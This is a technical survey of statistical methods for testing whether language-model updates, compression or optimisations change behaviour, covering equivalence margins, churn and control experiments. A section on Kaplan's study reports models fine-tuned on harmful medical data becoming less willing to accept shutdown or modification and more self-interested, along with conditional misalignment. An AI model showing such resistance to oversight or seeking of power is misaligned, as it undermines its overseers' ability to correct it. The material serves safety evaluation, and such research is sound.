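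In these image tests, the margin came from the data. Liu and Gandy propose choosing the smallest margin that gives the test a set power, such as 80%, when the distributions are identical. The margin then depends on the sample size instead of on what users can tolerate. With 100 scores per version instead of 1,000, the margin in the example above would grow to 0.33, or a shift of 25 points. As the sample grew, the margin would shrink towards zero, and even a trivial change would eventually fail the test. The calculation is more useful for planning, because a team can run it on pilot data to find out whether its budget covers enough scores to test the margin it has already chosen.

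### Harmless rewordings as the null hypothesis

Some audits of text use no margin. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) test the no-change null for free-text responses. They sample several responses before and after a change to the prompt or the model, and use embeddings to rate the similarity of every pair. They then compare the similarities among the original responses with those between original and new responses. They get a p-value by repeatedly swapping the responses' labels at random, as in the no-change test for mean vectors.

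The test also reports an effect size, but it is hard to compare with a margin because a value of about 0.2 can apparently occur without any detectable change. When Rauba and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer a medical question as a doctor, a nurse or another medical professional, the effect sizes were 0.20 to 0.25 and none was statistically significant. Telling it to answer as a comedian gave an effect size of 0.32, which was significant.

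They also compared other models' responses with GPT-4's and found significant differences for only two. They summarise this as most models aligning with GPT-4, although they warn elsewhere against interpreting a non-significant result as alignment.

A no-change test can also reject because of a difference in prompt wording that no user would care about. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two nearly identical wordings. From about 169,000 replies to each wording, they estimated that the model said yes 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% of the time to the other.

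They let the user list rewordings that should not matter, such as adding "Prof." before the name or full stops after the initials. The null hypothesis is that the new query's true rate of "yes" lies within the range that these rewordings produce. The test samples *m* rewordings, collects *r* replies to each and to the new query, and finds the rewording whose rate is closest to the new query's. It rejects the null if these two rates differ by more than a threshold *t*.

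There must be enough rewordings to cover the range. Acharyya and colleagues assume that the rewordings' true rates are spread evenly over a range of width *w*. If the new query's rate is also in that range, the probability that a given rewording's rate differs from it by more than *t* is at most 1 − *t*/*w*. The probability that all *m* rewordings differ by more than *t* is at most (1 − *t*/*w*)ᵐ. For a range of 20 points and a threshold of 5, this bound first falls below 5% at 11 rewordings.

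That calculation assumes the rates are known, and estimating them takes many replies. For a budget of 5 million replies, the procedure produced a design with 26 rewordings, about 192,000 replies to each and a threshold of 8.5 points. The theorem behind the test guarantees only that this design's false-positive rate is below about 12%, against a target of 10%, though the bound is loose. In the experiment, the test rarely flagged the added full stops and readily detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". It detected the smaller change to "geneticist" only with a large enough budget. Generating the replies took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200.

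Acharyya and colleagues compare queries to a single model and handle only yes/no replies, but their idea could also apply to updates. A team could measure how much the old version's refusal rate varies across harmless rewordings of a request, and flag the new version only if its rate falls outside that range. This would allow the most drift in the least reliable models. If the old version refuses a dangerous request between 60% and 95% of the time depending on its wording, a new version that refuses it only 60% of the time would pass.

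### What a tolerance means to the person who chooses it

People can judge whether a 2-point change in the refusal rate matters, but they can't judge an MMD of 0.05 by itself. The MMD also depends on the kernel. In the toxicity example at the start, increasing the kernel's bandwidth from 0.2 to 1 reduces the MMD from 0.53 to 0.013 with the same scores. Liu and Gandy set the bandwidth to the median distance between data points, a common rule that makes the same margin mean different things in different datasets. A team should therefore fix the bandwidth along with the margin.

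The neural-net distance is easier to interpret for pass/fail scores, where it is at most the net difference. But the test detects only much larger changes because it applies a penalty of ε per prompt. The table shows this for pass/fail scores with 10% churn and q close to 1/2.

| Tolerance ε | Net difference that equals the tolerance | Net difference above which wealth tends to grow |
|---|---|---|
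| 0.0038 | 0.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.0072 | 0.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 0.076 | 7.6 points | None (even 10 points, the most possible, is too small) |

Richter and colleagues base the tolerance on the effect of a familiar change, such as new sampling settings or a different prompt, instead of choosing a number directly. This works only if the familiar change is acceptable, and the resulting tolerance can vary widely. Adding examples to the translation prompt gave a tolerance about eight times as large for the 70B model as for the 8B one.

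A team can also choose its margin from the harm it wants to limit. If an update replaces a share *s* of the old answers with a known kind of bad answer, both the MMD and the neural-net distance equal *s* times the distance between the old answers and the bad ones. In the toxicity example, the MMD between the old version's scores and a set of scores that are all 0.8 is about 1.2. A team that would accept fewer than 1% of such answers should set its margin at 0.012.

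The same distance applies to every kind of change, so that margin also rules out a shift of 0.9 points between scores of 0 and 0.4, which may be harmless. With that margin, the bootstrap test would need about 75,000 scores from each version to have an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model. If neither version gives any highly toxic answers, counting them directly would establish the same 1% limit with about 300 prompts.

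## How margins are set, and what published claims report

The margin has to come from outside the data, and the same data can support different verdicts under different margins. For example, an update might raise the refusal rate on 8,000 borderline requests by 1 point, with a 90% interval from +0.4 to +1.6 points. With a margin of 2 points, the change is small enough to ignore. With a margin of 1 point, the result is undecided, and with a margin of 0.3 points, the change is large enough to matter.

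### Five ways to choose a margin

Suppose a team wants to know whether an update has made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The old version refuses 90% of them, and churn between the two versions is 7.2%. The table uses invented inputs to illustrate five common methods for setting the margin. The last column gives the number of prompts a non-inferiority test needs for 80% power if the refusal rate has not changed.

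| Method | Inputs | Margin | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of harm | 100,000 harmful requests a month, at most 500 extra harmful answers | 0.5 points | 17,800 |
| Same-model control | Two runs of the old version on 1,000 prompts, with 5% churn | 1.4 points | 2,270 |
| Convention | A figure that other studies use | 2 points | 1,110 |
| Standard deviation | One tenth of a standard deviation of 0.3 | 3 points | 495 |
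| Rater disagreement | Two people classify 4% of responses differently | 4 points | 280 |

Only the first method starts from consequences. A change of 0.1 percentage points on 10 million requests affects 10,000 responses. To choose a margin, the team divides the number of extra bad responses it would accept by the number of relevant requests. The requests counted must be of the same kind as those in the test set. If 1% of the 10 million requests are harmful, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate on harmful requests produces 100 extra harmful answers, not 10,000. The method is uncomfortable to use because someone has to state how many harmful answers are acceptable. It can also require more prompts than the team has, which leaves the result undecided. Widening the margin to suit the number of prompts available would defeat the margin's purpose.

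A same-model control sets the margin at the largest difference that randomness usually produces. With 5% churn between two runs on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05/1,000), or 0.71 points, so about 95% of differences between runs are within 1.4 points. This method is meant to avoid failing an update that differs from the old version no more than the old version differs from itself, but the margin only describes the precision of the test. The same method gives a margin of 4.4 points with 100 prompts and 0.14 points with 100,000, even though a 1-point fall does the same harm in each case. A more erratic model would also get a wider margin.

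An equivalence test is hard to pass when its margin is set equal to the noise. Such a margin is always 1.96 standard errors, so by the power formula an unchanged model would pass only 25% of the time. Adding prompts does not help if the team recalculates the margin for the larger test, because the margin shrinks with the standard error.

The control is more useful for planning because it shows how much churn to expect without an update. Its result depends on what the team holds constant between runs. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a response, one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A control that uses the same rule in every run would not measure this effect.

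For graded scores such as helpfulness, a team may set the margin at the typical disagreement between two people who rate the same response. A smaller change would be hard to notice in one response, but the test compares averages, and random disagreement mostly cancels out over many ratings. If ratings of one response have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 1,000 independent ratings has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Differences in strictness do not cancel out when the same few people rate everything. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate answers from ten chat models. They attributed 9% of the variance to the raters' general strictness and 36% to leftover noise. A margin based on total disagreement would mostly reflect the noise, and would permit more drift if the raters were poorly trained.

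Psychologists often express a margin as a fraction of the standard deviation, because many questionnaires have no natural units. The standard deviation of a pass/fail score is 0.3 at a refusal rate of 90% and 0.032 at 99.9%. Even a margin of a tenth of the latter, 0.32 percentage points, would let the failure rate rise from 0.1% to 0.42%. The tester also has to specify which standard deviation the margin uses. The standard deviation of the per-prompt differences between two versions is roughly the square root of churn, the share of prompts on which they disagree, so a margin based on it widens as the versions disagree more.

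One clear advantage of setting margins by convention is that nobody can adjust them to suit a particular result. Drug makers, for example, cannot choose their own limits for bioequivalence. Evaluations of language models have no agreed margin. Singh registered a margin of 2 points before his analysis and used it for every benchmark, which makes his comparisons consistent. But a 2-point difference may matter far more on questions about drug doses than on a geography quiz.

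### Margins in studies from 2026

Choi and colleagues describe their 10-point margin for the difference in puzzle accuracy between English and Korean as prespecified. They justify the margin by how they set difficulty. They adjusted each level until a reference model's accuracy was within 10 points of a target (75%, 50% or 25%), so a language gap below 10 points is smaller than the benchmark's own tolerance.

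This explains why smaller gaps mean little on the benchmark, but a user might still care about them. Ten points is also the minimum distance between neighbouring difficulty levels, and about two thirds of the weakest analysed model's English accuracy (14.7%). The largest observed gap was 5.0 points. With 2,400 puzzles in each language, its standard error is about 1.4 points if the puzzles are independent. A margin of 7.5 points would therefore have led to the same conclusion, but a margin of 5 would not.

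Aledhari and colleagues set a margin of 5 points for response fidelity. Their score measures how far an answer departs from an expert's reference answer, from 0 for complete agreement to 100. Raters used a five-level scale, so the margin is a fifth of the gap between adjacent levels. They call this departure "response drift", but they compared different models over one period, not successive versions of the same model.

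Aledhari and colleagues also call their margin prespecified, but they justify it with a result from the same study, noting that 5 points is far smaller than the gap of 30 to 48 points between the two best models and the other eight. That gap does not show whether 5 points would matter to someone choosing among the eight.

They report that all 28 pairs among those eight models were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 of them within 3 points. Their confidence intervals do not support this under the unpaired test they name. Llama and DeepSeek, for example, differ by 2.9 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the 90% interval extends to about 6.6 points. Even DeepSeek and Qwen, which both average 80.5, would fail the test at 3 points. A paired test would be more precise because the eight models' scores rise and fall together from question to question (the average correlation is 0.90). It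 would reduce the standard error for Llama and DeepSeek to about 0.8 points, small enough to establish equivalence within 5 points.

An equivalence test with a narrow margin can also miss differences that people notice. In Kim and colleagues' study, the two kinds of translation were equivalent within 3 points out of 100, yet raters could usually tell them apart when they saw them side by side.

### Compressed models that match their originals

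Singh collected published item-by-item results for compressed language models and their originals. The compressed models were 2023 models that volunteers had compressed and submitted to a public leaderboard, and versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the software company Red Hat had compressed and evaluated. This gave 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task.

| | Volunteers' models from 2023 | Red Hat's Llama 3.1 models |
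|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net difference, ignoring its sign | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different by McNemar's test | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because 11 comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different. Overall, 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons (71%) were neither. The share without a clear verdict is probably higher, since a significant difference need not exceed 2 points.

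Across both groups, median churn was 12.0% and the median net difference was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 34 right that the original had missed. The 90% interval for that net difference extends almost 7 points either side of zero, so identical scores did not establish equivalence even for accuracy.

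The five-to-one ratio partly reflects the size of the tests. If flips are equally likely in either direction, the median net difference is about

0.67 × √(churn / number of items)

Larger tests therefore have a higher ratio of churn to net difference. Balanced flips would produce the observed ratio of 5.2 in tests of about 90 items at the volunteers' median churn, and in tests of about 255 items at Red Hat's. Many of the comparisons are roughly this size because Singh counts each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, as a separate task. Chance and test size could explain much of the similarity between the two groups' ratios, from which Singh concludes that both generations of compression hide the disturbance they cause to the same degree.

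Splitting MMLU into subjects also leaves more comparisons undecided. At MMLU's median churn of 14.0%, any equivalence test with a 2-point margin needs at least about 950 items to pass, even if the two scores are identical, and MMLU subjects have only about 250 questions on average. Testing the whole benchmark would settle many of these cases, but only for average accuracy across subjects.

### Sixteen published equivalence claims

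Singh also audited claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. He searched papers on compression methods, official model pages and software documentation. He set the rules and the list of claims before calculating any verdicts. He found 17 claims but later excluded one, because the sentence recorded as a quotation was not in the source.

None of the 16 remaining claims had a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six reported a numerical result, such as the percentage of the original's score that the compressed model had kept. None of the sources released item-by-item results for the tasks in the claims, although three did for other tasks, so outsiders cannot run a paired test on any of the claims.

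The sources reported neither margins nor churn, so Singh used his own margin of 2 points and estimated churn from similar comparisons in his collection. Some of these were poor matches. For two papers on pruning, which removes parts of a network, he had to use churn from models whose weights had been stored at lower precision.

Singh could not assess five claims, because four reported too little and one used a graded score. He calculated that ten of the other 11 had enough items for an equivalence test. The exception was from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a method for storing a model's weights in as few as 3 or 4 bits each. The paper used 1,838 items, but Singh's formula required 2,010 at the estimated churn. At the lower quartile of the churn estimates the requirement fell to 1,364, so he concluded that whether the paper had enough items depended on an unknown churn rate.

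Because Singh's formula gives about 60% power instead of 80%, all these requirements need to rise by 39%. The GPTQ paper would then need about 1,890 items even at the lower quartile, so it falls slightly short throughout the range he considered. The other ten claims still have enough items. After the correction, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 8% fewer items than establishing equivalence within 2 points, whereas Singh states that it takes more.

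Having enough items only means that the test would have been informative. Singh stresses that he audited the evidence and calls none of the claims false. He also combined all the benchmarks behind each claim, up to 42,701 items, so a claim can have enough items for the overall average but too few for an individual benchmark.

Singh's item counts for different benchmarks are less reliable as a guide. He puts the requirement at 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions (about 3,000 and 1,040 after the correction). He attributes the gap to higher churn on MMLU. But judging by the number of comparisons per benchmark, all the MMLU results come from the volunteers' older models and all the GPQA results from Red Hat's newer ones. The difference in churn may come from the models instead of the questions, so a team should measure churn on its own pair of models.

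In an earlier version of the audit, Singh used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, reasoning that a claim of parity within 0.15 points sets a margin of 0.15. This raised the number of claims with too few items from one to five, or four after he excluded the claim with the graded score. He published the figure of four but withdrew it ten days later, because reporting a measured difference is not the same as stating how large a difference would be acceptable.

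TOST can never pass if the margin equals the observed difference, because the estimate lies on the edge and half of its interval lies outside. If the tester places the margin just beyond the interval, TOST always passes. A study that had no margin can still report the smallest margin at which its data would establish equivalence, which is the absolute net difference plus 1.645 standard errors. Readers can compare that margin with their own tolerance.

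Singh proposes that every equivalence claim state its margin, the result of a paired test at that margin, the churn, the number of items used, and the number required. He also proposes that developers release the item-by-item results, which take up only a few megabytes for a few thousand items.

### A ranking that depends on the calibration sample

The compression methods GPTQ and AWQ both run a small sample of text through the model to decide how to compress its weights. Singh tested whether the choice of this calibration sample affects which method performs better. He compressed four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits per weight, using both methods and five calibration samples. Each sample contained 128 passages from the same collection of web text, and both methods received the same passages. He then tested the compressed models on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,000 GSM8K problems,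 for a total of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

Changing the calibration sample reversed the ranking in 5 of the 8 combinations. On MMLU, the GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.7 points below the AWQ version with one sample and 1.8 points above it with another. Singh had decided beforehand that three reversals would be enough to support his hypothesis.

The evidence is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Accuracy varied across calibration samples by 5.5 to 17.5 standard errors on MMLU, far more than the choice of test questions can explain, but by only about 2 to 3.5 on GSM8K. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, so chance may have contributed to them. In three of the combinations with a reversal, averaging over the five samples gave a more stable ranking, which held in more than 95% of resamples.

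A team that releases one compressed model can run an equivalence test on that model without knowing how another calibration sample would have turned out. To claim that two compression methods are equivalent, a team needs several calibration samples and has to include the variation between them in the standard error. For Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ on MMLU, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across calibration samples, compared with a standard error of 0.4 points from the choice of questions. Adding questions would reduce only the 0.4-point error.

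Churn between the two methods was typically 12.7 times the net difference, compared with about four times in the published comparisons on the same measure. Singh infers that opposing flips cancel more completely between two compressed models than between a compressed model and its original. That may be true, but these tests were also much larger, and a larger test alone raises the ratio.

### Item-level changes between model versions

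Retraining can change individual answers even more. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question ten times with random sampling, which gave an accuracy for each question. Cacioli identified the questions that had changed with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's improvement exceeds measurement error. The index is the change in a question's accuracy divided by a standard error, and a question counts as changed if its index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

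Qwen's average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%. The index flagged 306 questions as improved and 254 as worse, together 28% of the total. Llama's average rose by 1.6 points. Cacioli reports that 21% of Llama's questions changed, but his counts of 321 improved and 270 worse add up to 30%, so the Llama result is less certain.

Some of these flags are noise. The index uses the same standard error for every question, although answers vary most when the model is right about half the time. On such a question, two sets of ten answers from an unchanged model will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, and a difference of two is enough for a flag. But most of the churn in Qwen is probably real. On 84% of its flagged questions, the number of correct answers changed by at least four out of ten, a change that would occur at most about 12% of the time if the model were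 unchanged.

Cacioli also ran a permutation test by randomly reassigning the version labels. Qwen got worse on 254 questions, below the test's threshold of 299, and he concluded that chance could have produced that many. However, keeping all 560 flagged changes and giving each a random direction also produces a threshold of 299. A test of that kind can show whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not whether the changes themselves are noise. Running the same version twice would show how many flags to expect from noise.

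Despite their net gains, Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and Qwen 3 got worse in law. In the other three subjects, each family improved on more questions than it got worse on. A lawyer who upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average could have ended up with a model that was less accurate on legal questions.

One answer per question is enough to estimate the net difference but is a poor way to identify which questions changed. When Cacioli compared single answers from the two Llama versions without random sampling, 83 of the 329 flips were on questions that the index had not flagged, and 179 of the 425 flagged questions did not flip.

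### A margin for net difference, churn or both

Whether the margin should apply to the net difference or to churn, the total number of responses that change, depends on whether it matters which responses change. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful requests, an update answers 42 that the old version refused and refuses 30 that the old version answered. Users then receive 12 more harmful answers. If every harmful answer does about the same damage, this net difference measures the change in harm, and the margin should apply to it. Churn then affects only the width of the interval.

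Churn matters in its own right when people rely on particular responses, for instance when a company has built software around answers that used to be correct. The net difference can never exceed churn, so limiting churn to 2% also keeps the net difference within 2 points. But random sampling can make that limit impossible to meet. If a model refuses each prompt with probability 0.9, two runs of the same model will have a churn of 18% on average.

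Same-model controls can remove this randomness. Let *p* be the old version's probability of refusing a given prompt and *q* the new version's. If the runs are independent, the expected churn on that prompt is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) between versions, 2p(1 − p) between two runs of the old version and 2q(1 − q) between two runs of the new one. Subtracting the average of the two controls from the churn between versions leaves

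p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Averaged over prompts, this excess churn is the mean squared change in refusal probability. It is zero only if the probability stays the same on every prompt. Suppose an update raises the probability from 0.9 to 1.0 on half the prompts and lowers it to 0.8 on the rest. The net difference is zero, and churn between the versions is 18%, the same as if nothing had changed. But the controls average 17%, so the excess is 1%. Its square root, 0.1, is the typical change per prompt, or 10 points. A team can set a margin for this figure more easily than for raw churn, but it has to run each version at least twice.

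Neither net difference nor excess churn separates new failures from new successes. If a single new failure could be serious, the team can set a separate limit on the share of prompts that the old version handled safely and the new one does not. With 42 such failures in 1,000 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 5.2%, so the update would pass a limit of 6% but not 5%. Some of these failures would occur even without the update, and a control that compares two runs of the old version shows how many.

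For most updates, the main margin should apply to the net difference, with separate margins for any groups of users or subjects where a loss would matter. A limit on new failures or excess churn is worth adding when the consistency of individual responses also matters.

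## Experiments with planted changes

When a team compares two real versions of a model, it doesn't know how much the behaviour changed, so it can't tell whether its test gave the right answer. Researchers therefore plant a change in a model (a positive control) and count how often the test misses the change. They also run the test on an unchanged model (a negative control) and count the false alarms. Richter and colleagues checked their betting test with fine-tuned checkpoints as positive controls and reseeded models as negative controls.

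A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) planted drift in long dialogues and tested alarm rules that had been developed on a different model. With Gemma 3 12B, one rule raised an alarm in 16 of 18 dialogues with drift and in 3 of 12 without. With Llama-3 70B, the same rule raised an alarm in 11 of 18 dialogues with drift and in 6 of 12 without, so it detected drift little better than chance.

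Simulation is a first check that takes little compute. Before running any model, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistic once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. Such a simulation can expose a faulty formula, but not a faulty prompt, scorer or server.

The planted change also has to be small enough to challenge the test. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, then used an automated procedure to describe how its answers differed from those of the uninstructed model. In all 144 runs, at least one description matched the persona. But the personas altered the answers in nearly every group of prompts, so this result does not show how small a change the procedure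 can detect.

### Harmful training data in known doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) planted changes of varying strength in two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by fine-tuning them on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In one training set all the answers were correct, and in the others between 1% and 100% were subtly harmful. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the harmful share, or dose, varied.

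Kaplan measures drift against the model trained on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data are harmless. Training only on correct medical answers lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

The test covers two dispositions, with 30 questions for each and six paraphrases of every question. The self-interest questions check whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. The oversight questions check whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Another language model gives each reply a behaviour score of 1 for aligned or 0 for not aligned. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

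Every model answered every prompt twice, so each model can be compared with itself as a control. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero for 2 of the 40 model set-ups, which matches the 5% expected by chance. The counts were 1 of 40 for oversight and none for harmful requests. Forty comparisons are too few to measure a false-positive rate precisely, since 2 in 40 is compatible with any true rate from about 0.6% to 17%.

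Kaplan also divided the variability of each comparison into three parts. Scoring the same replies twice measures the scorer's inconsistency. Two samples from one model differ because of both the scorer and the model's random word choice, so subtracting the scorer's part leaves the model's. The rest of the variability is real variation in drift from question to question. In six self-interest comparisons, the scorer accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. Even a perfectly consistent scorer would therefore narrow the intervals by at most about 8%, whereas doubling the number of questions would narrow them by 29%.

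A same-model control cannot reveal a bad scorer. A scorer that labelled replies at random would show no average difference between two samples from an unchanged model, but it would also show none between two very different models. Mislabelled replies shrink the measured difference between versions. Kaplan argues that a scorer's errors cancel when it rates both versions in the same way, but that is true only of a constant offset. For example, the classifier that Kaplan used for medical answers labelled every correct answer safe but only 77% of known harmful answers harmful. With that classifier, a true rise of 6 points in harmful answers would be measured as 4.6 points, which is inside a 5-point margin. Positive controls can expose this fault, and so can comparing the scorer's labels with those of independent reviewers. Kaplan used both. To check the main classifier, he and an AI assistant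 labelled a sample of 60 replies without seeing its labels. The classifier agreed with them on 96% of the replies that took a clear position.

### The smallest detectable drift

The smallest detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test of the null hypothesis of no change would detect 80% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The table gives Kaplan's figures in percentage points for comparisons in which he found little or no drift. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and the operator can switch this off. Llama has no reasoning phase.

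| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

Qwen with reasoning on has the best figures because it gives the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its scores are nearly all 1 and vary little. Detecting a 5-point drift in self-interest on the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. The harmful requests have the worst figures because there are only 35, with no paraphrases.

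These figures also show which equivalence tests are worth running. An equivalence test needs a margin of 2.93 standard errors to have an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model. That margin is about 5% larger than the smallest detectable drift. With a 5-point margin, only the self-interest questions with reasoning on meet this condition. A test on the harmful requests could not establish equivalence within 5 points even if the two versions scored exactly the same, because the 90% interval extends at least 6.5 points either side of the estimate.

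### Same weights, opposite verdicts

The next table shows the drift in self-interest, in percentage points, at five doses, with the verdict for a margin of 5 points. Negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Verdict | Qwen, reasoning off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | Small | −4.7 | Undecided |
| 50% | −0.9 | Small | −15.0 | Large |
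| 75% | −1.2 | Small | −30.4 | Large |
| 90% | −8.7 | Undecided | −36.1 | Large |
| 100% | −12.1 | Large | −42.9 | Large |

At a dose of 75% with reasoning on, the 95% interval runs from −3.2 to +1.4 points, and the 90% interval, which TOST uses, runs from −2.9 to +0.9. Both lie inside the margin, so the model passes the equivalence test. With reasoning off, the same weights give a 95% interval from −39.7 to −21.2 points, far outside the margin. Two later experiments with these weights measured drops of 21 and 23 points, so the drop is large in all three experiments, but its exact size is uncertain.

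Harmful medical advice followed the same pattern. At the 75% dose, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. Llama, which cannot reason before answering, drifted by 19 points on self-interest at this dose.

Kaplan offers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect again. Finally, reasoning raises every version's score towards 100%, which limits how much the scores can differ, though this cannot account for a 30-point gap. In a further experiment, 256 tokens (word fragments) of the model's own reasoning reduced the drift at the 75% dose from 23 points to 5. The same length of repeated dots reduced it only to 15, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters.

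Readings of Qwen's internal activations suggest that training had changed the model even when its answers looked normal. At the 75% dose, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. But such readings also need a control, because training on correct advice moved this one about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested.

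An equivalence verdict therefore applies only to the configuration tested, including how the team handles unfinished replies. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply that ran out of tokens and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the drift at the 75% dose was −4.4 points and statistically significant. With drift that large, a 5-point equivalence test would almost certainly be inconclusive. The original pass also does not account for differences of up to about 3 points between servers.

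The configuration also includes the wording of the prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three ways to keep a model trained on narrowly harmful data from becoming misaligned in general. All three reduced or removed the misalignment on standard questions, but it returned when the prompts resembled the training data. A team that plans to offer a model with reasoning on and off, or with several system prompts, should run the equivalence test on each combination and release the update only if all pass. As when testing several behaviours, this needs no correction for multiple testing.

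### A change that the overall score missed

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run with 47 questions on seven dispositions. In that run, fine-tuning Qwen on entirely harmful advice changed the overall share of aligned answers by −2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4), so a test of the null hypothesis of no change would not have rejected it. But the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest questions and about 16 points on oversight questions, although the fall on oversight was only borderline significant.

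With a 5-point margin, the overall result is undecided, so the team at least knows it has too little data. But with four times as many questions and the same average, the 90% interval would run from about −4.8 to −0.4 points, and the model would pass despite an 18-point fall in one disposition. Setting a margin for each disposition fixes this.

Kaplan had picked the two dispositions for their large shifts, so he wrote new questions for the main experiments. With reasoning on, self-interest then fell by 12 points instead of 18. Some shrinkage is normal, because an effect that stands out in a small sample is usually partly due to chance.

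The study is a single-author preprint on two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, with only one training run at most doses. Kaplan planned the experiments with a threshold of 5 points for "no effect", but he did not fix it as an equivalence margin before measuring. The choice of margin does not affect the contrast at the 75% dose, since any margin between 3 and 21 points gives the same pair of verdicts. It matters more for the claim that the model is safe with reasoning on, because the reference model gave answers that were not aligned 3.4% of the time, and a 5-point margin would let that rate more than double.

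### Optimisations that should change nothing

Some ways of speeding up a model leave its output distribution unchanged in theory, so they are useful negative controls. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that preserves the full model's probabilities. Kaplan used speculative decoding as a control in an earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). A language model rated answers to 220 prompts on a 7-point scale, and he fixed a margin of 0.3 points in advance. During development, the control exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

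In the final run, speculative decoding changed the average rating of Qwen2.5-7B by +0.05 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by −0.14. The 95% interval for Llama ran from −0.27 to −0.01. Because this excludes zero, a test of the null hypothesis of no change would find a loss, but the equivalence test passed the model. Kaplan traced the drop to long, multi-step problems but could not determine its cause.

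His positive controls were two shortcuts that skip some of the model's layers. They had lowered the score by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier runs, and they lowered it by 1.07 and 1.67 points in the new one. The test detected both, but the drops were much larger than predicted because he had changed the sampling settings and added harder problems. The size of a planted change's effect can therefore depend as much on the prompts and settings as on the change itself.

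In an ICLR paper, Kübler and colleagues ran their paired McNemar test on four supposedly lossless changes to Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated the same run, switched to different serving software, used one processor instead of eight, and moved to another type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the 25,282 answers flipped between right and wrong, but the test flagged none of the four changes. Four controls alone are weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because even a test with a 30% rate would pass all four about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence comes from 1,000 simulated experiments per setting, in which the false-positive rate stayed at or below about 5%.

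As positive controls, Kübler and colleagues used models that others had compressed. The test clearly flagged a pruned model that had lost 2.6 points and all three models with weights stored in 4 bits. One of the 4-bit models had lost 39 points, but the drop was much smaller when it ran in another program, which suggested a fault in the original serving software.

### Three ways to combine benchmarks

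An accuracy loss can be spread over many benchmarks or confined to one, so Kübler and colleagues combine the results in three ways.

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test once.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant loss, then simulates how often chance would produce a loss that significant on at least one benchmark.
- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the separate p-values, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution.

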